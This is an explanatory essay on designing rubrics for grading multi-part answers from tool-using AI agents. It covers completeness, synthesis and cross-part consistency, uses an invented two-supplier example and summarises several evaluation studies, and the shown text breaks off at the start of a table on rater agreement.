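# Human Rubrics for Grading Multi-Part Answers from Tool-Using AI Agents

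## What raters are asked to grade

A tool-using agent is an AI system that calls outside tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code, before it answers. People often ask such an agent for several things in one message. For example, a buyer choosing between two suppliers may ask for their sales figures, a comparison, an explanation and some advice. A message like this is a multi-part query, and a part is anything it asks for that a reader can mark as answered or unanswered on its own.

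Human raters score the agent's answers, often from one to five. They check whether the agent answered every part of the request, whether it combined its results, and whether the parts of the answer agree with one another. They follow a rubric that names the qualities to judge and describes what an answer needs to earn each score. No rubric has become standard. Research groups write their own rubrics, which differ in their scales and even in how they define basic terms such as "consistency".

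### Between the query and the answer

*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model on its own as static, meaning that its knowledge is fixed and it can only take in and produce text. An agent is such a model plus a harness, the software that runs the model through many steps and connects it to tools. For each tool call, the agent has to recognise what the request needs, pick a tool and supply the right inputs.

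The steps usually form a loop. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve agents 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, along with tools to search the web, open pages and run code. At each step the model either made one or more tool calls, and received the results before the next step, or wrote its final answer. The average run took 11 steps for one agent and 86 for another. The tool record is the log of tool calls and their results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, uses a broader term, "transcript", for a log that also includes the model's reasoning and outputs.

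An agent can do all of this properly and still write a poor answer. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) studied an assistant that chemists use at AstraZeneca. A model judge, which is a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater, graded 70 of the assistant's answers as complete, partially complete or not complete. In 63 cases the agent had made exactly the right tool calls, but 33 of those answers were graded less than complete, most often because the agent had left out the location of its results file. The count probably overstates the problem a little, because four of the runs with correct calls hit a step limit before finishing, and in an earlier check the judge was stricter than human experts whenever they disagreed about completeness. Even so, a rater who looked only at the tool record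 would have passed many answers that lacked something the user needed.

### An invented query and four answers

The firms, figures and answers in this example are all invented. A buyer asks an agent:

1. What were the 2025 revenues of Firm A and Firm B?
2. Which of the two grew faster?
3. What is one reason for the difference?
4. Which firm suits a three-year supply contract?

According to the tool results, A's revenue grew 10%, from 400 million dollars in 2024 to 440 million in 2025. B's grew 15%, from 200 million to 230 million. A search also turns up a trade article in which B's managers credit a second factory, opened early in 2025, for the growth.

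Four possible answers, W, X, Y and Z, all begin with the correct revenues, B as the faster grower and the new factory as the reason. They differ in what the agent writes about the contract.

| Answer | The recommendation |
|---|---|
| W | None. The answer stops after the reason. |
| X | "Choose Firm A, because it grew faster." |
| Y | "Choose Firm B. Long contracts work best with clear delivery terms and a good working relationship." |
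| Z | "Choose Firm B. It is the smaller firm, at 230 million against 440 million, but it is growing faster, and its new factory gives it room to take on a long contract." |

The first three parts follow an example in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which a user asks for the sales of two companies, which one grew faster, and one reason for the gap. *ResearchRubrics* classes this as a task of intermediate depth because the later steps depend on results from the earlier ones. Here too, nobody can explain why B grew faster before establishing that it did, and a wrong revenue figure in part 1 can make every later part wrong. When the group tested three commercial research agents, with a model judge applying the rubric, scores fell as the chain of dependent steps grew longer.

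Models seem to answer questions less well when they are combined in one message. In *Compound-QA*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared how two language models without tools answered compound questions and the same sub-questions asked one at a time. Both models did markedly worse on the compound version and gave much shorter answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model has to work out how the sub-questions relate, that material from one can interfere with another, and that people leave out words, as in "Which of the two grew faster?", which makes no sense without the line before it. Newer models have far surpassed these small open ones, so the size of the drop is only of historical interest, but the suggested causes lie in how people phrase requests.

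A rater can find errors within the parts of a multi-part answer and also in how the parts fit together. The second kind can occur even when every sentence about revenue in X and every sentence in Y is correct.

### Completeness, synthesis and consistency

Completeness is how many parts of the request the answer addresses. W is incomplete because it gives the buyer no advice on the contract. This fault is common in real systems. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, built an agent system that explains medical check-up results and noticed that some multi-part queries got a detailed answer to one request and little or nothing on another. Omissions can be hard to notice in a well-written answer. Wang and colleagues found fluent reports that covered the broad topic but left out names, values or dates the user had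 asked for.

Rubrics differ on whether a wrong answer to a part still counts as addressing it. It does in Kim and colleagues' rubric, where the judge marks whether the answer covers each requirement and scores accuracy separately. Sharma and colleagues combine the two, so a point counts only if the answer covers it correctly. Scoring coverage separately is more useful for multi-part answers, because a missing revenue figure and a wrong one need different fixes.

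Synthesis means combining results from several parts or tools to produce what the user asked for. Sharma and colleagues contrast it with "merely listing facts". Y lacks synthesis because, although its recommendation is reasonable and contradicts nothing, the agent could have written it without looking up any numbers. Wang and colleagues use a made-up choice between two subscription plans to show how a rubric can catch this. Their rubric includes separate items that check whether the answer gives both monthly fees, recommends a plan, and explains how the lower fee supports the recommendation within the user's budget. Y would meet the equivalents of the first two items but not the third.

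Answers like Y turn up in practice. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had language models write reports from web text that a search program had already retrieved. This is close to what a tool-using agent does, though the models did not choose their own searches. One query was about how to think about leaving a job for a fully funded doctorate at Princeton. The report covered the financial and psychological risks and then the career benefits, but never used the risks to decide anything. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a checklist. The taxonomy of agent failures in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) also has a category for failing to integrate information, separate from failing to understand the request.

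Cross-part consistency means that no part of the answer contradicts another. X is inconsistent because B is the faster grower in part 2 and A is the faster grower in part 4. Contradictions in longer answers are harder to spot. Another report in the study by Zhao and colleagues divided Chinese households into nine income groups. It put 1% of households in one group, 10% in the next, 45% in another and about 25% in the bottom four combined, and described one more as the lower half of 75%. Taken at face value, these shares total well over 100%, though each looks plausible alone.

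A consistent answer can also be false. *TVIR* (2026) instructs a model judge to count the contradictions in a report and to ignore whether its statements are true. Suppose an agent swapped the two growth rates in the invented example, named A as the faster grower throughout and recommended A for that reason. The answer would be consistent but wrong, and a rater could find the error only by comparing the answer with the tool record.

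So W, X and Y each fail on one quality and meet the other two, though the separation is not perfectly clean. The contract question was supposed to bring the buyer's findings together, so a strict rater might mark W down for synthesis as well as completeness. But what W does contain fits together well, because the growth comparison uses the revenues and the factory explains the gap. X raises a similar doubt. Its recommendation, unlike Y's, rests on an earlier finding, but the agent attributed that finding to the wrong firm. A rubric should settle in advance whether one mistake can lower an answer's score on two qualities.

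The labels need care because two studies can both report a consistency score while measuring unrelated things. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses "consistency" mainly to mean that an agent and its tools give the same result when someone repeats or rephrases a query. Kim and colleagues ask the judge, under the heading "Consistency and context", to decide whether the answer addresses the question in a suitable form. They cover contradiction between parts under their heading for compound queries.

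### One score or several

A full rubric has criteria, which are the qualities to judge, and level descriptions, which describe what an answer looks like at each score. Simpler tools lack level descriptions. With a checklist, raters mark only yes or no for each item, and with a bare scale from one to five, each rater has to decide what a three means. Researchers who test agents use the word "rubric" loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, call each pass-or-fail requirement a "rubric", so one task has about twenty of them.

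A rater can give a holistic score, which covers several qualities together, or analytic scores, with a separate score for each quality. Holistic scoring is quicker, since it takes one decision per answer, and it lets the rater respond to the answer as a user would. But a holistic score doesn't show the reason for the decision. W, X and Y might all get the same holistic score, and a developer could not tell from that score whether the agent forgets requests, contradicts itself or fails to use what it finds. Zhao and colleagues object to holistic scoring because failures of organisation, of explanation and of support for a claim occur at different scales in a report, and a single score combines them.

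Analytic scores keep the faults separate, but they take more work per answer and produce some odd results. The drug-discovery assistant once returned only an error message, and the model judge rated it clear while giving it zero on every other quality. The judge was following its instructions, because the rubric of Granqvist and colleagues defines clarity only as layout and readability. Anyone who looked at the clarity score alone would have been badly misled.

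The choice between holistic and analytic scoring also affects who weighs one flaw against another. A holistic rater privately decides how much a missing recommendation matters relative to a contradiction, and may decide differently the next day. With analytic scoring, the rubric's designer can set that trade-off in advance, in the rule that combines the separate scores into a final one.

### Why people still do the grading

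Part 1 of the invented query hardly needs a human rater, because a program can compare the agent's figures with 440 and 230. Anthropic's engineers recommend exact matching for questions of this type, and their example is a company's quarterly revenue.

Part 4 has no such key. Z recommends B, but an equally good answer could recommend A because it has nearly twice the revenue and is still growing by 10% a year. A program that compared that answer with a stored copy of Z would mark it wrong. Sharma and colleagues point out that research questions can have many valid solutions, and Granqvist and colleagues conclude that comparison with a single correct text cannot show whether an agent's open-ended output is useful. Someone has to read the answer and judge whether the recommendation follows from the findings. Even experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, as Anthropic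 notes, because the standard depends on the task and differs between, for example, a market scan and a scientific report.

Human grading is too slow and expensive for large tests. Wang and colleagues had 4,014 pass-or-fail requirements to check for twelve agents, with three runs of each, or roughly 145,000 decisions. They used a model judge, as most of the groups above did, but needed people to choose it. Two or three experts labelled each of 20 sample reports, 402 requirements in all, and the group picked the model that matched the experts' agreed labels most often. Granqvist and colleagues took a similar approach. Five specialists in AI for chemistry each scored 35 answers on four qualities, and the group used those 700 judgments first to select a model judge and then to supply it with worked examples.

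## Splitting the query into parts and marking each one

The buyer's query in the invented example came with its four parts already numbered. Most people write a sentence or two of running text instead, so someone has to split the query into parts before a rater can mark them. How that person splits it can change the score even when all the raters agree about what an answer contains.

### Making the list

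*Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), a study of questions about novels, gives a short rule for splitting questions. The study's system searches an index of one book and writes a paragraph in reply. It is close to a tool-using agent, though it follows a largely fixed sequence of steps. Ten people split each question into parts, then scored the system's answers from 1 to 10. They counted each "what", "which" or "who" as a part, along with each item in a list and each named thing in a comparison. The rule needs extending for agents, because people also give them instructions. For example, "Compare the two and recommend one" has at least two parts but no question word.

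Each part of a query should make sense on its own. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to find what a generated text leaves out. In one of its methods, the model first replaces words such as "he" with a name and splits joined statements, so that a sentence crediting George Orwell with two novels becomes two claims. A rubric writer can treat a query the same way, rewriting "Which of the two grew faster?" as "Which of Firm A and Firm B grew faster from 2024 to 2025?"

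When a condition applies to several parts of a query, each part needs its own copy of it. Yang (2026), in *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis*, built an agent system that makes these copies before it answers. In Yang's example, a user asks about three weeks of changes in heart rhythm, exercise and sleep, and also asks for a joint analysis and advice. The system splits this into five requests and copies the three-week limit into each one it applies to. Without that copy, a rater might accept an answer about sleep that covers only the last few days.

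The way parts are counted can change an answer's score. The buyer's first line names two firms, so it holds two parts under the rule of Sumit and colleagues, but someone who splits by line would count one. W, the answer that stops before the recommendation, covers 3 of 4 parts (75%) if the two revenues count as one part and 4 of 5 (80%) if they count as two. An answer that gives everything except the revenues drops from 3 of 4 (75%) to 3 of 5 (60%). Splitting the first line therefore gives the revenues more weight and the recommendation less.

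Counting the two revenues as separate parts is better, because an agent can find one and miss the other. The rubric can label them 1a and 1b so that the contract question remains part 4. If the recommendation matters more to the buyer than either figure, the rubric can explicitly give it more weight.

Repeated requests of the same kind are easy to miss. Yang tested the splitting step on 180 questions, and the system recognised every kind of request present, scoring 100%. The score fell to 94.4% when the measure also included the number of requests of each kind. A rubric with one line for "gives the revenue figures" has the same weakness, since a rater may tick it after seeing only one figure.

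Some queries ask for a list without saying how long it should be. If the buyer had asked for "some risks of each firm", no particular risk would be required. Unless the rubric states a minimum, one rater may accept a single risk where another expects five. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) write rubrics for questions about photographs, and a model judge applies them. For a strict list, such as the core ingredients of a dish, they write one check per item. For a flexible list, they set a minimum, such as two dishes out of seven acceptable ones, and give smaller credit for further items.

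The list should also record which parts depend on others. In the buyer's query, part 3 depends on part 2, and part 4 should draw on all the earlier parts. Wang and colleagues had experts divide each research task into subtasks, usually two to four, and label each one as looking something up, computing, comparing or reasoning. Under these labels, part 2 is a comparison that depends on computing two growth rates, which the buyer didn't ask to see. When one mistake affects several parts, the rater can mark each part as written and note where the mistake began, so that the scoring rule can deduct points for it once or several times.

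Dependencies also affect what evidence the rater needs. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested tool-using agents on dialogues of three successive requests. They gave their model judge only the tool results from the request it was marking, and they acknowledge that it could penalise an agent for reusing something found earlier. Someone marking the buyer's recommendation should therefore have the tool record for the whole run.

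The rubric writer should finish the list of parts before anyone reads an answer. Otherwise, a rater who reads W first may assume that its tidy, correct statements cover the whole request. In the study of novels, each rater identified the parts while looking at a reference answer and the system's answer, so two raters could have divided the score by different numbers of parts. Kim and colleagues avoided this by defining each query's requirements in advance.

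A finished list can still be faulty. Wang and colleagues checked low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightened those that were too easy. After a list changes in this way, raters need to mark every answer to the query again, because scores from the old and new lists are not comparable.

### What the user asked for and what the user would expect

The buyer would probably welcome the growth rates but didn't ask for them. Sharma and colleagues call such points implicit requirements, and give the example of an explanation of a medical treatment that also mentions side effects or costs. Even the leading research agents in their tests averaged under 68%, mainly because they missed implied context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved. A rubric can include implied points, but it should keep them out of the count of parts. Otherwise the completeness score depends on how many expectations the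 rubric writer happened to think of.

Whether a point is implied is separate from whether the answer needs it. Sharma and colleagues call a criterion mandatory if an answer is inadequate without it and optional if it only makes a good answer better. They give mandatory criteria the largest weights. Mentioning a dangerous side effect could be mandatory even if the user never mentioned side effects, while giving the price of the treatment might be optional. Wang and colleagues label every requirement on both scales.

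Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, sort sub-questions by their role in an explanation. A core sub-question is central to the main question, a background one supplies helpful context, and a follow-up is something the user might ask next. For "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?", the effect of freezing on nutrients is core, freezing methods are background, and differences in cost and taste are a follow-up.

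These labels suit a broad question whose parts the user has not spelled out. They don't help much with the buyer's query, because the buyer asked for every part, so all of them would count as core. "Mandatory" and "optional" are more useful labels there because they can separate the requested parts from extras such as the growth rates.

Sorting by role also takes judgement. Xie and colleagues asked five people to label 200 sub-questions and treated the majority label as correct. On average, each person matched the majority 74.6% of the time, but only 64.3% on background sub-questions. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. For the question of why natural gas prices had risen, some people thought the current level of gas reserves was core and others thought background.

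The main study used 200 complex questions. The language model GPT-4 generated about 20 sub-questions for each and sorted them into the three types. Xie and colleagues then asked the main questions to three commercial answer engines, You.com, Perplexity AI and Bing Chat, which resemble tool-using agents because they search the web before answering. GPT-4 also marked which sub-questions each answer covered, and its marks matched human judgments on 83 of 100 samples.

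| Answer engine (2024) | Core sub-questions covered | Background | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 42% | 20% | 14% |
| Perplexity AI | 54% | 20% | 17% |
| Bing Chat | 49% | 14% | 9% |

The engines covered the core sub-questions more often than the others but still missed about half of the core ones. This is probably partly because Xie and colleagues asked for answers of around 300 words, which leaves little room for 20 sub-questions. The engines also date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, which can search for many steps and write much longer reports.

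The method is now more useful than the numbers. Xie and colleagues checked the retrieved pages as well as the answer, so they could tell whether an engine had failed to find information or had found it and not used it. Depending on the engine, 18% to 32% of the core sub-questions had answers in the retrieved pages but not in the written answer.

They also looked at people's preferences in an older set of paired answers. The weights that best predicted those preferences were 1 for core coverage, 0.5 for background and −1 for follow-ups. People seem to have disliked answers that covered questions nobody had asked, which is a good reason not to let optional extras make up for a missing part.

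### Marks for a single part

The simplest mark is pass or fail, which Wang and colleagues use for each requirement. Sumit and colleagues had their raters mark each part as correct, partly correct, missing or wrong. The number of parts answered then set a ceiling on the score. With these four marks, a rater can distinguish W's missing recommendation from one that rests on a false figure.

Kim and colleagues mark each part of a query as covered, partial or missing, "regardless of correctness". They compared two versions of their health check-up system, which consults a person's records and medical documents. The test set had 120 Korean queries, each combining two to four requests, and five synthetic sets of records. The multi-agent version identified the requests in a query, ran a specialised agent for each, and merged the results. The single-agent version picked out one request and ran only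 the agent for that request.

Four model judges, not people, applied the rubric, which scores seven qualities from 0 to 2. One of these, the handling of compound queries, is scored using the marks for each part and whether the parts fit together without contradiction. For this quality, the main judge gave the single-agent setting an average of 1.72 and the multi-agent setting 1.91. The other three judges also found a clear improvement.

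The single-agent score is surprisingly high, given that this setting ran only about a third of the agents the queries needed. Perhaps the agents often answered requests outside their speciality, or the judges were generous in marking parts as "covered".

Other schemes differ in whether they score wrong content lower than missing content. Chen and colleagues use four verdicts (meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts) and penalise a contradiction more than a gap, so that a cautious answer scores higher than a confident false one. *DeepRubric* (2026), which is about training research agents, scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and gives 0 for both missing and incorrect content.

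| Source | Marks | Does the mark tell missing from wrong? | Who marked | What they graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumit and colleagues | Correct, partly correct, missing, wrong | Yes | People | A system that searches one book |
| Kim and colleagues | Covered, partial, missing | Wrong content can count as covered; accuracy has its own score | Model judges | A health check-up system with one or several agents |
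| Chen and colleagues | Meets, partially meets, missing, contradicts | Yes | Model judge | Models answering questions about photographs |
| *DeepRubric* | 0 to 4 | No | Model judge | Research agents |
| Wang and colleagues | Pass, fail | No | Model judge, with people labelling a sample | Tool-using research agents |

Marking coverage separately from correctness makes coverage quick and easy to mark. A rater needs only the query and the answer, and can see that the answer gives a revenue figure for Firm B without knowing the true one. Separate marks also show what a change has improved. In the health study, coverage improved in the multi-agent setting, but three of the four judges found no significant change in numerical accuracy.

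However, coverage alone can make a bad answer look good. In the same study, the main judge found that more multi-agent answers misstated whether a result was normal (7 against 3) and more got the direction of a trend wrong (4 against none), but invented numbers fell from 6 to 2. The counts are small, but none of these errors necessarily lowers a coverage mark. Coverage marks can also reward making things up, because an agent that invents a revenue for Firm B earns "covered", while one that honestly reports finding nothing may earn "missing".

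Giving each part two marks avoids most of this. The rater first marks the part covered, partly covered or missing, and then, if there is anything to check, correct or wrong. Suppose an answer attributes B's growth to the new factory but has it opening in 2023 instead of 2025. The rater would mark this part covered and wrong, whereas with the four marks of Sumit and colleagues, the rater would have to choose between "partly correct" and "wrong". But the buyer's five parts then require up to ten decisions, and the second mark takes longer because the rater has to consult the tool record.

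### Which parts go missing

*Compound-QA*, the test by Hou and colleagues, gives some idea of what raters should look for. It contains 1,500 compound questions of five types, such as asking for causes and then effects, or for an evaluation and then suggestions. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked them. Nine open models answered without tools, and a model judge decided whether each answer was at least as good as the reference.

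Hou and colleagues describe three typical errors: skipping a sub-question, blending two related ones into a single incomplete reply, and drifting off topic. A rater with a fixed list of parts can easily spot a skipped one. Blending is harder to mark because one sentence can legitimately answer several parts. For example, "B grew faster, thanks to its new factory" covers parts 2 and 3 of the buyer's query. The rater should accept a shared sentence only if it contains a separate answer to each part.

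Hou and colleagues also tested whether a sub-question's position mattered by reordering sets of three independent factual questions for two models. One model averaged about 50% success on questions at the beginning or end and 45% on those in the middle. The other did only about one percentage point worse in the middle than at the beginning. Such weaknesses may shrink as models improve, since the strongest of the nine models, Qwen3, matched or beat the reference answer in 76% to 90% of cases, depending on the subject. Still, checking the middle of a long query carefully takes a rater little effort.

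An agent can cover most parts on average and still fail to answer many queries in full. The best agent that Gholami and colleagues tested resolved 69.6% of single requests but completed all three requests in 39.8% of dialogues, according to a model judge. Those requests came one after another, not in one message, but the arithmetic is similar for a multi-part query. A report on an agent's completeness should therefore give both the share of parts covered and the share of answers that cover every part.

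### Hard cases

**The answer reports that nothing was found.** Sumit and colleagues count "the book does not say" as a missing part, which is fair in their study because every question came with evidence from the book. In other settings, the information may not exist, and some of the tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote require the agent to acknowledge missing evidence or state a limitation.

The rater can decide by looking at what the agent tried. If suitable searches returned nothing, the part is still missing, because the buyer has no figure, but a note of "nothing returned" keeps readers from mistaking the gap for carelessness. The rater should check that the searches were suitable. The first version of the book system claimed in 127 answers that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the information. A redesigned version, which planned its searches better, answered 114 of those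 questions.

**The agent found the evidence but did not use it.** The final version of the same system retrieved three of the four chapters needed to put some episodes of *The Prisoner of Zenda* in order, then replied that the passages did not contain the list. An earlier version had a checking step that often rejected good evidence because the book did not use the question's exact words. In both cases the part is missing and the system is at fault, but a rater can establish that fault only from the tool record. If the agent claims that Firm B publishes no revenue figures when its own search results contain one, the part is wrong.

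**No available tool could answer the part.** Test designers often remove such requests beforehand. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had a model strip out instructions to create files. Real queries still contain them, so the rubric writer should identify them while listing the parts. If the buyer asks for Firm B's confidential order book and the agent has only public sources, the best possible reply is to say clearly that it cannot get this information, and that should count as covering the part.

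A broken tool is different, since the information would normally be available. Gholami and colleagues automatically fail a request when the tools return only descriptions of themselves and no data. This happened in 20 of 70,740 requests. A human rater can likewise mark the part missing and record a tool failure.

**The answer only implies the point.** Suppose the agent writes that A's revenue grew 10% and B's grew 15%, but doesn't say which grew faster. Dejl and colleagues count a statement as covered if something in the text entails it, so part 2 would count. *DeepRubric* is stricter and gives its top mark only to content the answer addresses explicitly.

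Entailment is a sensible test for facts, as long as it leaves the reader little work to do. If the answer gives only the revenues for both years, the buyer still has to calculate the growth rates, so "partly covered" is fairer. A recommendation needs to be explicit. A list of B's strengths does not entail that the buyer should choose B, because someone who values size could still prefer A. If the answer stops at that list, part 4 is missing.

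Kim and colleagues mark each requirement separately because a single score for overall completeness may favour wordy answers. Their multi-agent answers scored higher than the single-agent ones but were also about a third longer, and they could not rule out that length contributed to the higher scores. Sumit and colleagues told their raters not to reward length and to deduct up to half a point for padding. The scores in that study had almost no correlation with length (0.10).

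Raters can guard against this by highlighting the words that answer each part. Xie and colleagues similarly required GPT-4 to identify the relevant passage whenever it judged a sub-question covered. If a rater cannot find a sentence to highlight for part 4 in a three-page report on the two suppliers, they should mark that part missing, even if the report discusses contracts at length.

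## Judging whether the results are brought together

An answer can earn full marks on every part and still be of little use. Y covers all five parts of the buyer's query and contains no false figures, but its advice on the contract uses none of the research before it. Raters need a separate criterion for synthesis to catch this, broken down into features that anyone can find in the text.

### Four checks

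| Check | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|
| Does a later part use an earlier finding? | No. The advice mentions neither revenue, growth nor the factory. | Yes. It uses all three. |
| Does the answer draw the comparison or recommendation the user asked for? | Yes: "Choose Firm B." | Yes: "Choose Firm B." |
| Does it state how the finding supports the conclusion? | No | Yes. The new factory gives B room for a long contract. |
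| If sources conflict, does it deal with the conflict? | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Graders can quickly test whether an answer uses earlier findings by swapping the firms' names. Y's remark about delivery terms would fit "Choose Firm A" just as well, but Z's reasons would become false, because Firm A is larger and grew more slowly.

A finding can also reappear without supporting anything. Suppose the agent writes, "Choose Firm B. It grew 15% and opened a factory in 2025." This uses the research, but the buyer has to work out why a factory matters for a three-year contract. In Sumit and colleagues' study of novels, human raters deducted points for a weak connection like this one, though fewer than for a missing connection.

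The check for a recommendation overlaps with completeness. Sharma and colleagues use "Compare X and Y and recommend one" as their example of an explicit requirement, not of synthesis. The simplest approach is to score W's missing recommendation only under completeness, and to judge synthesis on the conclusions W does contain.

The invented tool results contain no conflict, so neither answer could pass or fail the last check. Suppose a second article put B's 2025 revenue at 210 million dollars. B's growth would then be 5%, below A's 10%, and the answer to part 2 would depend on which article the agent believed. The agent should choose one figure and give a reason, or tell the buyer that the recommendation depends on which is right. Printing both figures without comment doesn't reconcile them. When values conflict, the health check-up system built by Kim and colleagues always gives precedence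 to the user's screening record. That rule is sensible, but a user can't judge it unless the answer mentions the conflict. Raters need the tool record here, since an answer that leaves out one source shows no sign of the conflict.

### How published rubrics word the criterion

Sharma and colleagues ask whether the agent "connects and synthesizes information across multiple sources or sub-parts of the query". In their example, a summary of several studies on renewable energy should identify overall trends. Because of the "or", an agent answering a multi-part query could meet this criterion by synthesising its sources but not the parts of its answer. It might combine three articles to explain B's growth and then ignore that explanation when it recommends a firm. A rubric should specify which kind of synthesis it requires.

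Sumit and colleagues are more specific about the connection. Two language models wrote reference answers to their questions about novels, and a third graded those answers out of 100. It gave up to 20 points for the relation between the passages, up to 20 for drawing on all the required chapters, and up to 30 for accuracy. The relation depended on which of eight types the question belonged to, including a chain in which each event leads to the next and a pair of scenes that mirror each other. One question about *Black Beauty* asks which cough the narrator hears three times and what it comes to mean. An answer that lists three scenes with a coughing horse has found the evidence, but it also needs to explain that the scenes trace one horse's decline.

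The same approach works for the buyer's query. Part 2 calls for a comparison, part 3 for a cause and part 4 for a choice with reasons. A criterion for part 4 could read: "The recommendation gives at least one finding from parts 1 to 3 as a reason and explains why it matters for a three-year contract." Y fails this and Z passes. A well-argued case for Firm A would also pass, because the criterion requires the recommendation to use the findings but doesn't say which firm to recommend.

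Kim and colleagues ask whether the parts are combined "without contradiction or fragmentation". This wording is short and easy to remember, but it covers two faults with a single mark. X contradicts itself and Y fails to connect its advice to its findings, and the mark would not show which fault an answer had. "Fragmentation" also suggests an answer in visibly separate blocks, whereas Y reads smoothly.

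Testing for synthesis is somewhat at odds with the usual advice to keep rubric items small. *DeepRubric* instructs a model that audits rubrics to require each item to be atomic (testing one thing) and independently judgeable, but also warns against reducing a rubric to "a checklist of isolated facts". A rubric can meet both demands if the one thing an item tests is a connection between parts of the answer. For example, "uses B's growth as a reason for the recommendation" tests a connection, whereas "states that B grew 15%" tests only a fact.

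Some published "synthesis" scores measure much more than whether an agent brings its results together. In *MiroEval* (2026), synthesis is a report-quality score with five components, including coverage, specificity and insight. An agent could therefore raise its synthesis score by adding detail, without connecting its results.

### How often agents fail to combine results

Sharma and colleagues used model judges to test the research agents that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offered in 2025. They report that synthesis and implicit requirements together accounted for 45% to 50% of all failures, while explicit factual retrieval and communication quality each accounted for less than 20%.

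For each task, Sharma and colleagues divided the failed criteria in a category by all the failed criteria, then averaged over the tasks that had that category. If a report fails ten criteria and three of them concern synthesis, the synthesis share is 30%, whether the rubric had three synthesis criteria or nine. The synthesis failure rate would be 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. The figures therefore don't show that agents failed synthesis criteria more than twice as often as explicit ones.

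The share that belongs to synthesis is also unclear. In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues attribute the same 45% to 50% to implicit criteria alone. Implicit and explicit criteria are the two largest groups in the benchmark, so the low share for explicit criteria probably means agents met them more reliably. The figures don't support a similar inference about synthesis.

Synthesis failures, like failures on explicit requirements, were mainly on mandatory criteria, while most failures on implicit requirements were on optional ones. By that standard, an answer like Y is inadequate, not merely unpolished.

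There seems to be no published breakdown of the same criteria for newer agents. The nearest later results use different categories. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, had a model judge score reports on 50 expert-level tasks from 1 to 10. Systems did well on format and style, mostly above 7, but less well on fulfilling the request and on analytical soundness. Searching the web didn't help with analysis:

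| Model | Analytical soundness, reasoning only | With web search | As a research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.48 | 5.13 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5 | 6.18 | 6.08 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 | not tested | 5.37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.33 | 4.34 | 4.69 |

Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in diverse outside information can make the problem definition and the structure of the argument less clear. The drop for GPT-5 is too small to mean much, and analytical soundness is broader than synthesis. But Sumit and colleagues saw something similar when they redesigned their system for answering questions about novels. Their fourth version found 72% of the chapters a question required, up from 52% for the second, yet a model judge flagged more of its answers as wrong (30% against 22%). The fourth version no longer had summaries of the whole book, and it did badly on questions about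 why the book is arranged as it is. When they restored the summaries, the judge flagged 21% of answers.

Agents sometimes do better at analysis than at handling data and calculations. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that, of all responses from three agents based on o3, Claude and Gemini, 63.3% passed on analytical rigour, but only 51.4% passed on data integrity and 42.9% on precise execution. In precise execution, errors in one calculation often carried over into the next. On work full of numbers, a rater who concentrated on synthesis would miss these more common faults.

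### Steps solved apart and together

Marking parts separately assumes that an agent that can do each part can probably do the whole. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on language models without tools. Each of its 180 test questions requires a choice based on common sense and then one arithmetic step. In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model must work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items must be stored there. The drill, the cords and the leaf blower are electrical, so the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

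Alazraki and colleagues also asked about each step separately. In one version they asked only which items belong in the cabinet, and in another they named the electrical items and asked only for the total.

| Who answered | Both steps right when asked separately | Combined question right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 selected models, average | 80% | 51% |
| All 61 models, median | nearly 75% | 42% |
| People without expert training | 78.9% | 82.8% |

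The 45 people worked without calculators and found the combined questions no harder than the steps. Their score on the combined questions was slightly higher, possibly because different people answered the steps and the combined question for each item. In about three-quarters of the cases where one of the 16 models failed a combined question, that model had answered both steps correctly when asked them separately.

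The length of the questions explains only a little of this. When Alazraki and colleagues added the unneeded numbers to the common-sense step, most models did worse, but the drop was much smaller than on the combined question. The kind of reasoning seems to matter more. On two older tests, which chain two facts or two sums, the models did about as well on the whole question as on its steps. The gap appeared when a question mixed common sense with arithmetic, as the buyer's query mixes growth rates with a judgment about a contract.

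These models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may have closed much of the gap, but the lesson for grading doesn't depend on the gap's size. Someone who had scored only the separate steps would have expected about 80% from models that got 51% of the combined questions right. The parallel with grading is loose, because Alazraki and colleagues posed the steps as separate questions, while a rater finds all the parts in one answer. Still, the gap is a good reason to score the combined result directly instead of inferring it from the marks for the parts.

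### Is synthesis too subjective to score?

Two raters can check a revenue figure against the tool record and get the same result. Judging whether an answer "brings its findings together" seems more subjective. If it is, raters should agree much less about synthesis than about facts.

Few studies report both, and the clearest comparison uses two model judges rather than people. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score the same 240 answers from 0 to 2. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

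| Quality | Same score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
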